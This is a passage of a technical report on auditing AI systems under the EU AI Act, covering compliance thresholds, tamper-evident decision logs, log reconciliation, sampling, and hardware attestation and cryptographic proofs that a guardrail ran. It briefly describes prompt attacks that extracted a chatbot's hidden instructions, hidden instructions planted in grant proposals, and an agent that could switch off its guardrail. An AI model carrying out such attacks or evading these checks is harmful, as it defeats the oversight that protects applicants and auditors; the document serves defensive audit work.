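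*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) finds that ready-made compliance checkers are better at identifying which legal category may apply than at assessing the duties that follow. For example, a questionnaire can establish that the lender scores creditworthiness, but not whether its filter works.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports the most favourable trial, which applied 43 purpose-written checks for the AI Act to an advisory chatbot and a marketing text generator. The checks found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot and all four in the generator. Auditing the chatbot this way took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures. However, two systems are a small sample, and matching a manual audit does not show that either method found every problem.

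### Whether "appropriate" can become a number

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) argues that no single threshold can define an appropriate level of accuracy. Someone has to choose the metrics, the balance between them, the test data and the acceptable result, and each choice involves a judgment about which harms matter. The paper's example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always answered "no" could be right nearly every time and still miss every patient who has it. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use. An app that replaces a dermatologist has to perform better than one that supplements visits to a family doctor.

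Technical standards may not settle these judgments, because European standards bodies usually avoid them and focus on procedure. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) favours automated compliance but acknowledges critics who think compliance with the Act may be impossible to measure, partly because there are no agreed benchmarks for concepts such as bias.

Paul and Nandy accept that the Act supplies no number. They reply that a company has to choose one anyway, and that it should record the choice and its reasons where an assessor can challenge them. For resistance to attacks, they calculate the required pass rate as

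threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest decline the provider will tolerate, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. If a provider claimed 97%, tolerated a decline of 3 points and used a floor of 90%, its system would have to pass 94% of the tests. If it had claimed 91%, the threshold would be the 90% floor. A provider can therefore get an easier test by claiming less, but the threshold can't drop below the floor, so it matters a great deal who chooses the floor.

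The paper's own results show how easily a report can omit the important number. Attacks on the chatbot extracted its hidden instructions in 23% of attempts and obtained prohibited advice in 8%. The paper counts both as failures against the declared threshold but does not state the threshold.

Recording a judgment does not make it correct, so the reply does not refute the objection. But the two positions overlap, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also want providers to document how they chose their thresholds. The Act's Annex IV already requires providers to justify their metrics. The disagreement matters most when a company presents a pass as proof that it obeyed the law. Paul and Nandy themselves warn that a pass certifies only the checks someone wrote, using thresholds someone chose.

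When a policy records the reason for a threshold, an auditor can at least dispute that reason. In their sample policy, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues justify the gender threshold of 0.80 with the "Four-Fifths Rule", a 1978 guideline from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. An auditor could reasonably ask why a US hiring guideline should apply to lending in Europe. None of the format's 16 properties records who approved the threshold, so a company would have to record this elsewhere, such as in the file's version history.

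Companies also do not have to choose alone. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) proposes open working groups in which field experts write, test and maintain shared policy templates. The proposal concerns organisations that share data and models, but lenders, regulators and patient groups could write a template for health filters in the same way. The lender could still set a lower threshold than the template's, but it would have to explain the difference.

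## Logs that tie each AI output to the configuration in force

Software can check that every refused loan links to a configuration version and a filter result only if the lender's system saved both when the loan was refused. Ordinary monitoring often saves neither. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurer in a dispute over what an AI assistant told a claims officer. The insurer's monitoring data show that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), but not which version of the system prompt was in force or whether a person reviewed the answer.

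### A record for the disputed loan

If everything had worked as intended on 5 March, the lender's record of the application might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "record_number": 48213,
  "date": "2028-03-05",
  "server": "loans-2",
  "config_version": 13,
  "config_hash": "9c41...e7",
  "prompt_hash": "52bd...08",
  "input_hash": "b06e...3a",
  "guardrails": [
    {"time": "10:42:05", "name": "content safety", "result": "pass"},
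    {"time": "10:42:06", "name": "health filter", "release": "2028-02-20",
     "call_id": "hf-90412", "result": "masked 1 passage",
     "output_hash": "77d2...c4"},
    {"time": "10:42:12", "name": "output check", "result": "pass"}
  ],
  "model_call": {"time": "10:42:07", "model": "credit-model-4",
     "release": "2028-01-15", "text_hash": "77d2...c4"},
  "override": null,
  "recommendation": "refuse",
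  "decision": {"time": "10:42:30", "by": "officer-12", "result": "refuse"}
}
```

The configuration hash links the decision to version 13. Each server should compute the hash from the settings it has loaded. If the software copied the version number from a deployment list instead, a server that had missed the update would record version 13 while running version 12. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this mistake by hashing the same policy text that its evaluator reads. Someone who replaced the evaluator could still produce false records, which hardware-signed evidence is meant to prevent.

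The value `77d2...c4` appears twice because the text that left the health filter was the text that the model received. If the two hashes differed, the model might have read the original application even though the filter had run. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), which describes a protocol for recording evidence about AI decisions, proposes a similar comparison between the action a system authorised and the action it carried out. The protocol also uses separate records for a decision, the resulting instruction, its execution and its observed effect. This makes it harder to pass off a decision to block something as proof that the system blocked it.

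The input hash partly solves the problem of keeping health data, because the lender doesn't have to keep the original text. If the applicant still has the application file, the auditor can hash that copy and compare the result with the record. The copy has to be identical, down to the last space. Hashing protects short entries poorly, as Abak warns. Anyone with the hash of a diagnosis could hash a list of diseases and look for a match.

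`"override": null` shows that the software looked for an override and found none. If the lender omitted the field when there was no override, an auditor couldn't tell whether the software had checked. An entry that contained only "health filter called" would also be of limited use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action appears in the log and whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct it.

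Companies can save records like this in practice. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail system that saves its decision, the policy version and the outcome for every interaction. The paper also cautions against treating the share of requests a filter blocks as its error rate, because measuring errors requires examples with known correct answers.

### What OpenTelemetry records about guardrails

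OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard field names for software monitoring. It records a request's path through a system as a trace, which consists of smaller records called spans, one for each step.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover parts of the lender's record, but they cover models much better than guardrails. The comparison below uses the field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and one field specific to Amazon Bedrock.

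| What the auditor needs | Nearest OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|
| The model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| The system prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` for the text, `gen_ai.prompt.name` for its name |
| The version of the AI agent | `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Why the model stopped writing | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` |
| The score from a check | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` |
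| Which Bedrock guardrail applied | `aws.bedrock.guardrail.id` |
| The configuration hash, the guardrail's version and any override | None in the general list |

The Bedrock field holds only the guardrail's identifier, according to Libelektra's documentation page *AWS_BEDROCK_GUARDRAIL_ID*. The identifier would show that the lender used its loan guardrail, but not whether it was version 12 or 13. The evaluation fields could hold a filter's score, but a score doesn't show whether the system acted on it.

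The lender can add its own fields, but another lender will probably name them differently. The conventions may still improve. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still labelled "Development" and had no official release. A standard field for the active configuration hash would be a small addition and would help auditors more than most of the token-use fields.

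### How Traccia looks for guardrails

Traccia, the monitoring platform that Naik and colleagues presented in July 2026, builds on OpenTelemetry and searches traces for signs of guardrails. The clearest sign is a label that a developer attached to the guardrail's code. Traccia also searches for signals from the model's provider, such as a reply that ended with the reason `content_filter`, and for certain keywords in tool error messages. After each request, it determines whether the system called a model or used tools, and lists any guardrails that seem to be missing.

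This could reveal a model call with no protection. But a label shows only what a developer called a piece of code, and a function labelled "guardrail" might do nothing. A provider's filter that runs and finds nothing may leave no signal, so it can look the same as a filter that never ran. Traccia probably wouldn't check for a health filter in particular, so it might not raise an alert if an application passed the content safety check but skipped the health filter. If applications from a broker's website went through software without Traccia, there would be no trace to examine.

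Naik and colleagues, who work at the company behind Traccia, evaluated it with one worked example and compared its features with those of eight other platforms. The example was an AI loan assistant with two guardrails, both labelled by the developers, so it tested the easiest case. They did not measure how often Traccia misses a guardrail or reports one that isn't there. They could test this by switching off guardrails in a known share of requests and counting how many of those requests Traccia finds.

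Traccia exports its evidence as a file with a hash, but the hash can't reveal changes made to the traces before the export. To detect those changes, the system needs to hash each record as it writes it.

### Chained hashes and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it. With H for the hash function, the first three links are:

```text
hash 1 = H(starting value + record 1)
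hash 2 = H(hash 1 + record 2)
hash 3 = H(hash 2 + record 3)
```

If the lender later changes "filter skipped" to "masked 1 passage" in record 1, hash 1 no longer matches. If the lender recalculates hash 1, hash 2 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the first break.

However, the lender controls the whole log, so it could also recalculate every later hash and produce a valid chain that contains a false record. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system with a chained log, acknowledges that a complete rewrite is detectable only if an outside party holds one of the original hashes.

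A chain is also inconvenient for checking a single record, because the auditor has to recalculate all the links between that record and a trusted hash. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. For four records:

```text
hash 1 = H(record 1)    hash 2 = H(record 2)
hash 3 = H(record 3)    hash 4 = H(record 4)
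left   = H(hash 1 + hash 2)
right  = H(hash 3 + hash 4)
root   = H(left + right)
```

To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the lender supplies the record, hash 4 and the left-hand hash. The auditor calculates hash 3, then the right-hand hash, then the root, and compares it with a root they already trust. The proof needs two hashes for four records and one more each time the log doubles. A log of a million records (about 2^20) therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

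This lets the auditor check the disputed loan without seeing any other applicant's record. The calculations are also fast. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an ordinary Apple processor, and checked a proof in about four millionths of a second.

The lender can still delete personal data if it plans for this. In the system that *aiAuthZ* describes, the chain covers hashes of the sensitive content instead of the content, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases the content. Deleting whole records is harder. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that the operator must then keep the relevant roots and proofs, or accept a date before which nobody can verify the log.

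### Different logs for different people

These methods also don't stop the lender from keeping two logs. It could show the supervisor one in which the filter ran on 5 March, and show its insurer another in which the filter failed. Each log would pass every check, because each would match its own root. The supervisor and the insurer would discover the difference only if they compared roots.

An outside witness can make this comparison easier. The lender might send the latest root to the witness every hour, and the witness would sign the root together with the time. In Abak's protocol, the witness signs the log's identity, its length, and the number and hash of its latest record. The witness doesn't need to see any applications. If the lender removed or altered record 48213 after the witness signed a root that covered it, the log would no longer match that root.

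But a careless or dishonest witness could sign two conflicting versions. Abak suggests using several witnesses, letting observers compare what they have received, or relying on a public log.

Public logs already work on a large scale for websites. Certificate Transparency publishes the certificates that browsers use to identify sites, in logs that operators may only add to. Anyone can request a proof that a certificate is in a log, or a consistency proof, which shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. The proofs stay small even for very large logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. The lender could publish its hourly roots in a similar log without publishing anything about its applicants.

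The lender could also give each applicant a receipt showing that the decision was recorded. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt for each recorded decision, and whoever keeps it can later demand the matching record. If the refusal letter of 5 March had included such a receipt, the applicant could have proved any later removal of record 48213.

### Records that nobody wrote

Hashes and witnesses protect a record only once it exists. If the server never wrote a record for the disputed loan, the next application's record would take its place in the chain and every link would verify. Missing records are the hardest problem for an auditor who relies on logs, and designers of tamper-evident logs often acknowledge it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says its system protects the events it records and that completeness is "an explicit non-goal". The checking function in *PerceptFence* (2026)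 accepts an empty log as valid.

Records can go missing even when no one is dishonest. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. The system stores each decision permanently before it answers, and does not answer if it can't. Shaw caused crashes, network failures and full disks in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, and found a record for every decision the system had returned. For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm each record before storing it safely. Crashes then destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, yet every remaining chain still passed verification.

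Storing first is slower. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could typically handle about 58 decisions a second, or roughly five million a day. That is far more than most lenders need but might be too slow for a popular chatbot. Some stored decisions also reached the client too late or not at all, so a stored permission doesn't prove that the agent acted on it.

This design still covers only the requests that reach the filter. An application that bypasses the filter may also bypass its log, so the auditor needs a record from another source to find that application.

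### Comparing the filter's log with the bill

The lender's suppliers hold useful records of this kind. The developer bills the lender for model calls, and the cloud company logs each use of the health filter. Neither company relies on the lender's own log, so an auditor can compare their records with it. The figures below are invented and leave out the extra model calls that the lender's output check makes.

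| 5 March | Number |
|---|---|
| Model calls on the developer's bill | 10,000 |
| Health filter checks in the cloud company's log | 9,940 |
| Filter checks that match a model call | 9,900 |
| Filter checks with no model call | 40 |
| Model calls with no filter check | 100 |

Going by the totals, 60 applications appear to have skipped the filter. Matching the two logs entry by entry shows 100 model calls with no filter entry. The totals differ by only 60 because 40 other applications went through the filter and then timed out before reaching the model. The auditor therefore needs an identifier that appears in both logs, and a monthly invoice with only a total would not be enough. The 100 unmatched calls need explaining, but some may have gone through the filter and lost their log entries afterwards.

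Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends doing this matching in both directions, against an independent record that must include every relevant action. In a hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its AI agent sends outside the firm. The auditor compares the agent's log with the permissions recorded on one server and the deliveries recorded on another. If the permission log is complete, one delivered email without a permission disproves the claim. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every email. When records are missing and no exception is proven, Zhao calls the claim "undecidable". By that standard, the claim that "the filter checked every application in March" is undecidable from version 13 alone.

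A gateway (a server that requests pass through on their way to the model) can supply another independent count. As Wang points out, it counts only the traffic that passes through it. A counter that numbers each request has the same limit. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found that gaps in such numbers give a good estimate of lost records when every request gets a number and the losses are independent. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway in a simulation, the estimate's range almost never included the true total.

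Theodoro also tests capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, as a way to estimate how many actions no log recorded. Suppose one log contains 900 applications, another contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log contains 80% of the applications in the first, so it probably contains about 80% of all applications, which makes the total about 1,000. The two logs together contain 980 different applications, so about 20 are probably missing from both.

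Theodoro ran a live test, repeatedly stopping and restarting monitoring components, and the 95% interval included the true total in 269 of 277 usable runs. Another 23 runs had data problems. If they count as failures, the method no longer clearly meets its 90% target. The estimate also depended heavily on a record of end results, such as the final state of a database. Without that record, the interval included the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs. For the lender, the record would be its list of loan decisions.

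The calculation assumes that the logs lose records independently, which is often untrue. If both logs miss all the applications from the broker's website, they will match closely and look complete. Theodoro found that even modest differences in which actions the logs lost could ruin the estimate, with no sign of error in the output. Even a correct estimate of 20 missing applications would not show whether the disputed loan was among them.

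### How many applications to sample

If matching every application is impractical, the auditor can examine a random sample. If a share p of applications skipped the filter and the auditor examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one that skipped it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 1% of applications (p = 1%), a sample of 300 (n = 300) has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of detecting it, even if the lender processed a million applications.

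A sample of 300 is less likely to catch rarer faults. If one application in a thousand skipped the filter, the sample would have only a 26% chance of including one that did, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 for the same 95% chance. Short failures are also easy to miss. If the filter was off for one hour in a 90-day period with steady traffic, a sample of 300 from the whole period would have about a 13% chance of revealing it.

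The formula also assumes that the auditor can tell from each sampled application whether the filter ran, and that the lender can't influence which applications the auditor gets. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the developer's list of model calls or the lender's list of loan decisions. The filter's own log contains only applications that went through the filter, so a sample from it would never include a skipped one. The lender should also hand over the root of its log before it learns which applications the auditor has chosen. Otherwise the lender could fabricate convincing records for just those 300.

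A clean sample would be reasonable evidence that the filter rarely failed to run, but weak evidence about the disputed loan unless that application was in the sample. An applicant disputing a decision therefore needs the record for that application more than the average across all of them.

### What the loan officer did

Even a complete software log may leave out much of what people did. In 2026, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argued that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk systems that people and AI operate together. It argued that many serious failures happen because nobody is sure who is responsible, the person who should check the AI doesn't, or nobody properly repairs a mistake. These failures may not produce a software error.

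The lender's record shows that officer-12 refused the loan 18 seconds after the output check. It doesn't show whether the officer opened the application, knew that the filter had removed a passage, or had the authority to disagree with the recommendation. If the officer normally follows the AI's recommendations, the system in effect makes the decision, even if the lender documents it as advisory.

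The paper proposes a minimum set of fields for such cases, including transfers of authority, the AI's declared and actual roles, points where a person should check the work, attempts to correct mistakes, and who made the final decision. It illustrates them with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about fares. These examples show how the fields would apply, but not whether recording them would help auditors find more failures. The legal argument is also open to dispute, since Article 12 doesn't specify what most logs must contain.

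Some of these fields would be easy to add. The lender could record which documents the officer opened, what the screen showed, and whether the officer gave a reason. The lender would have to limit this monitoring, because it also collects detailed data about employees. Officers might also learn to leave an application open for two minutes without reading it. As Zhao observes, no log can establish what an approver understood. An auditor could learn more by adding test applications with obvious errors in the AI's recommendation and counting how many of those errors the officers correct.

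## Hardware attestation that a declared guardrail ran

Everything in a log comes from the program that writes it. If the lender had replaced its health filter with a program that recorded "masked 1 passage" without masking anything, the hash chain would still have verified, and an outside witness would still have signed the root. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence of which program was running, from a source the lender doesn't control. Some processors and cloud machines can provide this evidence through remote attestation. They run the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents the machine's other software can't read or change, and sign a statement that identifies the code loaded there.

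### From loading the code to checking the signature

Suppose the lender had put version 13, the health filter and the program that runs them into one image, a file with everything the TEE needs. On 5 March, the process would have gone as follows:

1. The TEE loads the image and computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. The program filters the application and hashes the text before and after.
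3. The program passes these hashes to the hardware, which signs them together with the measurement. The lender can't extract the signing key.
4. The lender stores the signed attestation with its record of the loan.
5. The auditor checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one for version 13, and compares the first hash with the applicant's copy of the application.

The measurement covers only what the TEE loaded at the start. If the program downloaded its settings afterwards, versions 12 and 13 of those settings would produce the same measurement. The lender has to build the settings into the image, or have the program hash them and add that hash to the signed data.

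Someone checking a live system also sends a random number (a nonce), which the hardware includes in the signed statement. This stops the company from presenting an old attestation as a new one. An auditor who arrives in September couldn't have sent a nonce in March, so an attestation from March needs a reliable date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes adding a timestamp from a trusted outside authority.

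### What the auditor must know beforehand

According to *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a verifier needs endorsements and reference values. Endorsements are usually certificates from the hardware's manufacturer showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine TEE. Reference values are the measurements the verifier should expect.

Reference values are harder to obtain. An auditor can't interpret a measurement without knowing which program produces it. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical image, the auditor can build the image and compute the measurement. Otherwise the auditor has to trust a value that someone else supplies, and, as with any hash, a value that the lender first supplied in September would prove little. Bicakci would have the organisation sign a list of approved hashes when it adopts a policy, and publish the list in a log that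 it can't rewrite without detection. He would prefer an independent body to maintain the list, because an organisation that maintains its own has a conflict of interest.

The auditor also needs software that can read the attestation. Each kind of TEE has its own format, and cloud companies sometimes add another layer. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats Intel's and AMD's TEEs as four platforms, because each counts as one platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud and another elsewhere. With TrustMee, the machine under inspection can supply its own checking program, which the verifier runs in isolation and identifies by its hash. The auditor still has to decide which checking programs to accept, since a dishonest lender could otherwise supply one that approves everything.

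### A public wrapper around a private agent

An outsider can check a measurement most easily when the code is public, but companies often want to keep their system prompts and agent designs secret. Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues, therefore splits the system in two. At startup, the TEE measures a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.

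They tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to messages, running on GPT-5.1. The TEE was AWS's Nitro Enclaves. Inside it, the wrapper ran a small server that was OpenClaw's only route to a language model, so the guardrail could check each input, tool call and output on the way through. In their notation, with Hash for the hash function, x for the user's input and r for the response, the attestation contains

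m = Hash(wrapper, including the guardrail)

d = Hash(x, r)

and AWS's signature on both. The user recomputes m from the public code and d from the conversation, then checks the signature against AWS's certificate. The user never needs to see the agent.

The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering. They altered the guardrail code, changed a random byte of the attestation 100 times, and changed a random byte of the response 100 times. The measurement revealed the altered code, the signature check caught every altered attestation, and the hash caught every altered response. These results show that the software performs its checks correctly, which is expected of any sound use of hashes and signatures. The researchers did not test whether an agent could disable the guardrail from inside the TEE, or whether a developer could send requests around it.

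Keeping the agent private also limits what an auditor can learn. The developer could rewrite the system prompt between two requests, and both attestations would still match. If the auditor needs to know which `loan_prompt.txt` was in use, the wrapper has to hash that file too and include the hash in the signed data. The hash would reveal almost nothing about a long prompt.

### Speed, cost and accuracy

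The researchers measured the delay with Llama Guard 3 and with Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | Ordinary server | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

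Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough. An extra second or so hardly matters for a loan decision.

The TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run OpenClaw, mainly because the whole image has to fit in memory. The difference is only about $130 a month. The ordinary server was also very small, so a company whose agent already needed a larger one would see a smaller relative increase.

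The guardrails were much less reliable than the attestations, which would have been equally valid for right and wrong verdicts. Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe material. Loki caught 81% of the false items in its test set but also flagged 39% of the true ones.

### Ways around the wrapper

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5.1 ran outside the TEE. The wrapper sent text to the services hosting them and used their answers. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper was programmed to call a particular service, and the wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine one. The user still has to trust the service to run the right model. The lender would have the same problem with the filter it rents. An attested wrapper could show that the filter returned "masked 1 passage", but not which release of the classifier produced that result. To prove that, the cloud company would have to run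 the classifier in a TEE as well.

A flaw in the wrapper could also undermine the proof. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might switch off the guardrail after the hardware takes the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts, which the machine doesn't execute as code. This restriction would suit the lender's system because its private part is mostly a system prompt.

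The researchers' chat demonstration linked question and answer more weakly than their main design because its attestations covered only the response, without the user's input. This matters little for a long, specific reply, but a loan system might return only the word "refuse", and an attestation of that word would fit every refused applicant. The lender should therefore include the hash of the application and the record number in the signed data.

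Attestation also can't reveal requests that never enter the TEE, so the auditor again has to start from the list of loan decisions and ask for each one's attestation. If the lender had promised to attest every decision, a missing attestation would be a breach even if nobody could establish what happened instead.

A lender could still cheat by assessing the unfiltered application on one server, then running the same application through the TEE for the record. The attestation would correctly show that the filter ran, even though the lender ignored the TEE's result. To make this harder, the loan officers' software could reject any recommendation without a valid attestation, and the auditor could check that software too.

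### Attesting a test score, a calculation or an evaluation

Whereas Proof-of-Guardrail concerns whether a guardrail ran, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses TEEs to prove how a model scored on a test. The developer wants to keep the model secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't prepare for them. Both send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A user can later receive an attestation that a reply came from the model with that score.

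The prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It had to use ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run AI models, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares ordinary processors with GPUs and leaves out the extra cost of the trusted execution environment (TEE). The researchers expect TEEs on GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

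They also had to compress the model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version, which ran on a GPU and had room for longer inputs. The two versions produced toxic output at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%. The protocol lets a developer test a compressed model and then deploy the full one, so an auditor should ask whether the relevant score is likely to be the same for both.

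This method would complement Proof-of-Guardrail. An auditor could test the lender's health filter on secret applications, including some that mention "chemo", and link the score to the filter's hash. The attestation from 5 March would then show that the filter with that score processed the disputed application.

A large model may not fit in a TEE. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Jin) describes AFTUNE, a system that runs the model on ordinary hardware and checks parts of the calculation later. AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks, hashes the intermediate results between blocks and sends the hashes to the client. The client chooses some blocks, and a TEE recalculates them. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrong and the client checks ten at random, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the wrong blocks.

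This comparison is difficult because two chips can round the same calculation slightly differently. With bfloat16, a number format that many AI services use, these differences were sometimes as large as the changes an attacker would need to make. The researchers recommend using at least float32, a more precise format, to check a model's answers. In their tests on two language models, the recording made fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) take 11% to 36% longer.

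AFTUNE could help an auditor check whether the classifier in the health filter calculated its score as specified. It would not show that the lender had called the filter. The cloud company would also have to keep the intermediate results from March until September, which could take a lot of storage.

Bicakci's design for grant applications produces the record closest to what the loan auditor needs. A public agency uses a language model to help score proposals, and it keeps the scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. The system removes hidden instructions to the model from each proposal, such as white text on a white background, and reports what it found. It then produces a signed bundle with hashes of the original file, the cleaned version and the output, along with the measurement of the model and criteria.

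However, the cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the attestation doesn't cover it. An auditor would have to repeat the cleaning on the original file and check that the hash matches. This is feasible if the cleaning follows fixed rules, but if a health filter uses a classifier that the supplier has since retrained, it might remove different passages. The lender would do better to put the filter inside the TEE. Bicakci has not built a prototype, so the resources the full design would need are unknown.

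### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A company can also prove mathematically that a model performed a calculation correctly. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the company to one set of model weights (the numbers the model learned in training). It then writes the calculation as a set of equations and proves that the model's answer satisfies them.

Much of the work in a language model consists of adding up long lists of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a method called sumcheck verifies such a sum without repeating the addition. In each round, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the answer from the prover, here the company, halves the remaining problem. A sum of 2^n terms therefore takes n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. A prover with a wrong sum would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.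 In practice, the company can derive the challenges from hashes of its own earlier messages, so that anyone can check the finished proof later.

If the proof also hides the weights and other private data, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Its security depends on cryptographic assumptions, and no chip maker has to vouch for the machine. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation works only on chips with suitable TEEs, which excludes some of the specialised chips that AI companies use.

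The main objection to such proofs has been the computation they require. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered this prohibitive for large language models. An earlier system, zkLLM, had taken 803 seconds to prove the processing of 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. But in November, Solberg (2026) reported in *Sable* that proving 4,096 tokens on a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds on a single newer GPU. The time per token was about 17 times lower than zkLLM's, for a model more than twice as large.

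A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the lender had 10,000 model calls of that size on 5 March, proving them all would cost about $640, and the proofs would take up about 1.4 terabytes, at 135 mebibytes each. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge and would gradually reveal secret weights, so Solberg recommends them for models whose weights are already public.

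Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that hides the weights. One purpose is to let users detect when a routing service has secretly substituted another model. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal deployment needs to process the input, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a similar overhead of 70 to 95 times. According to Solberg, a proof is only about 19 megabytes but by default checks just one token of the reply. This would be a serious limit for a chatbot, but less so for a filter that answers "safe" or "unsafe".

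Both systems prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI calculations can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The company therefore has to serve the whole-number version to customers, so that the proof covers the calculation that produced their answers.

Song's alternative leaves the ordinary calculation unchanged and proves that random samples of it are correct, allowing for rounding. By default, it accepts a response even if just under half of the computation is wrong, assuming that most ways of saving money would affect more than that. A company can choose a stricter limit, but proofs then take more computation. The prototype took 450 seconds to prove a response from a small model with 0.6 billion parameters.

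A proof about the main model also does not show that a guardrail ran. Song's system does not cover outside classifiers unless the company commits to them separately. The auditor of the disputed loan would need one proof for the health filter, another for the main model, and a hash showing that the filter's output was the main model's input.

### Who could forge an attestation

Hardware attestation requires trust in the vendor, a weakness that cryptographic proofs avoid. According to the guide *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), users of AMD's TEE have to trust that AMD built no back doors into its chips, keeps its root keys secure, distributes genuine certificates and has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS both runs the cloud and signs the attestations.

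*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two practical attacks, disclosed by researchers in 2025, that rely on physical access to a machine. On Intel's TEEs, such attacks can expose the signing key, which lets the attacker forge attestations. The vulnerability comes from how the processors encrypt memory, so a full fix requires new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for one. A blog post by the company noze, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the TEE on its H100 chip is meant to prevent.

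This matters more for an audit than for most uses of TEEs. A customer usually wants protection from the cloud company or other users of its servers, but an auditor may suspect the company that owns the machine. If the lender ran the TEE in its own building, it would have a motive to forge attestations and access to the hardware. If the TEE ran on a cloud company's server, the lender would probably need help from the cloud company's staff to forge them.

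Ordinary attestation doesn't show who manages a machine. In Sakurai's solution, each organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it manages. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the certificate, which adds about five milliseconds. An auditor could use this to confirm that the disputed application ran in the cloud company's data centre. The method depends on the organisation guarding its own machines, so a certificate from the lender would be much weaker evidence.

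A stolen signing key could also cast doubt on older evidence, because someone who extracted it in August could create an attestation that appears to date from March. The lender could protect its genuine attestations by having an outside witness record their hashes when they are created. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. However, a flaw in any one of the TEEs could then leak the secret model or questions.

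### What commercial services attest

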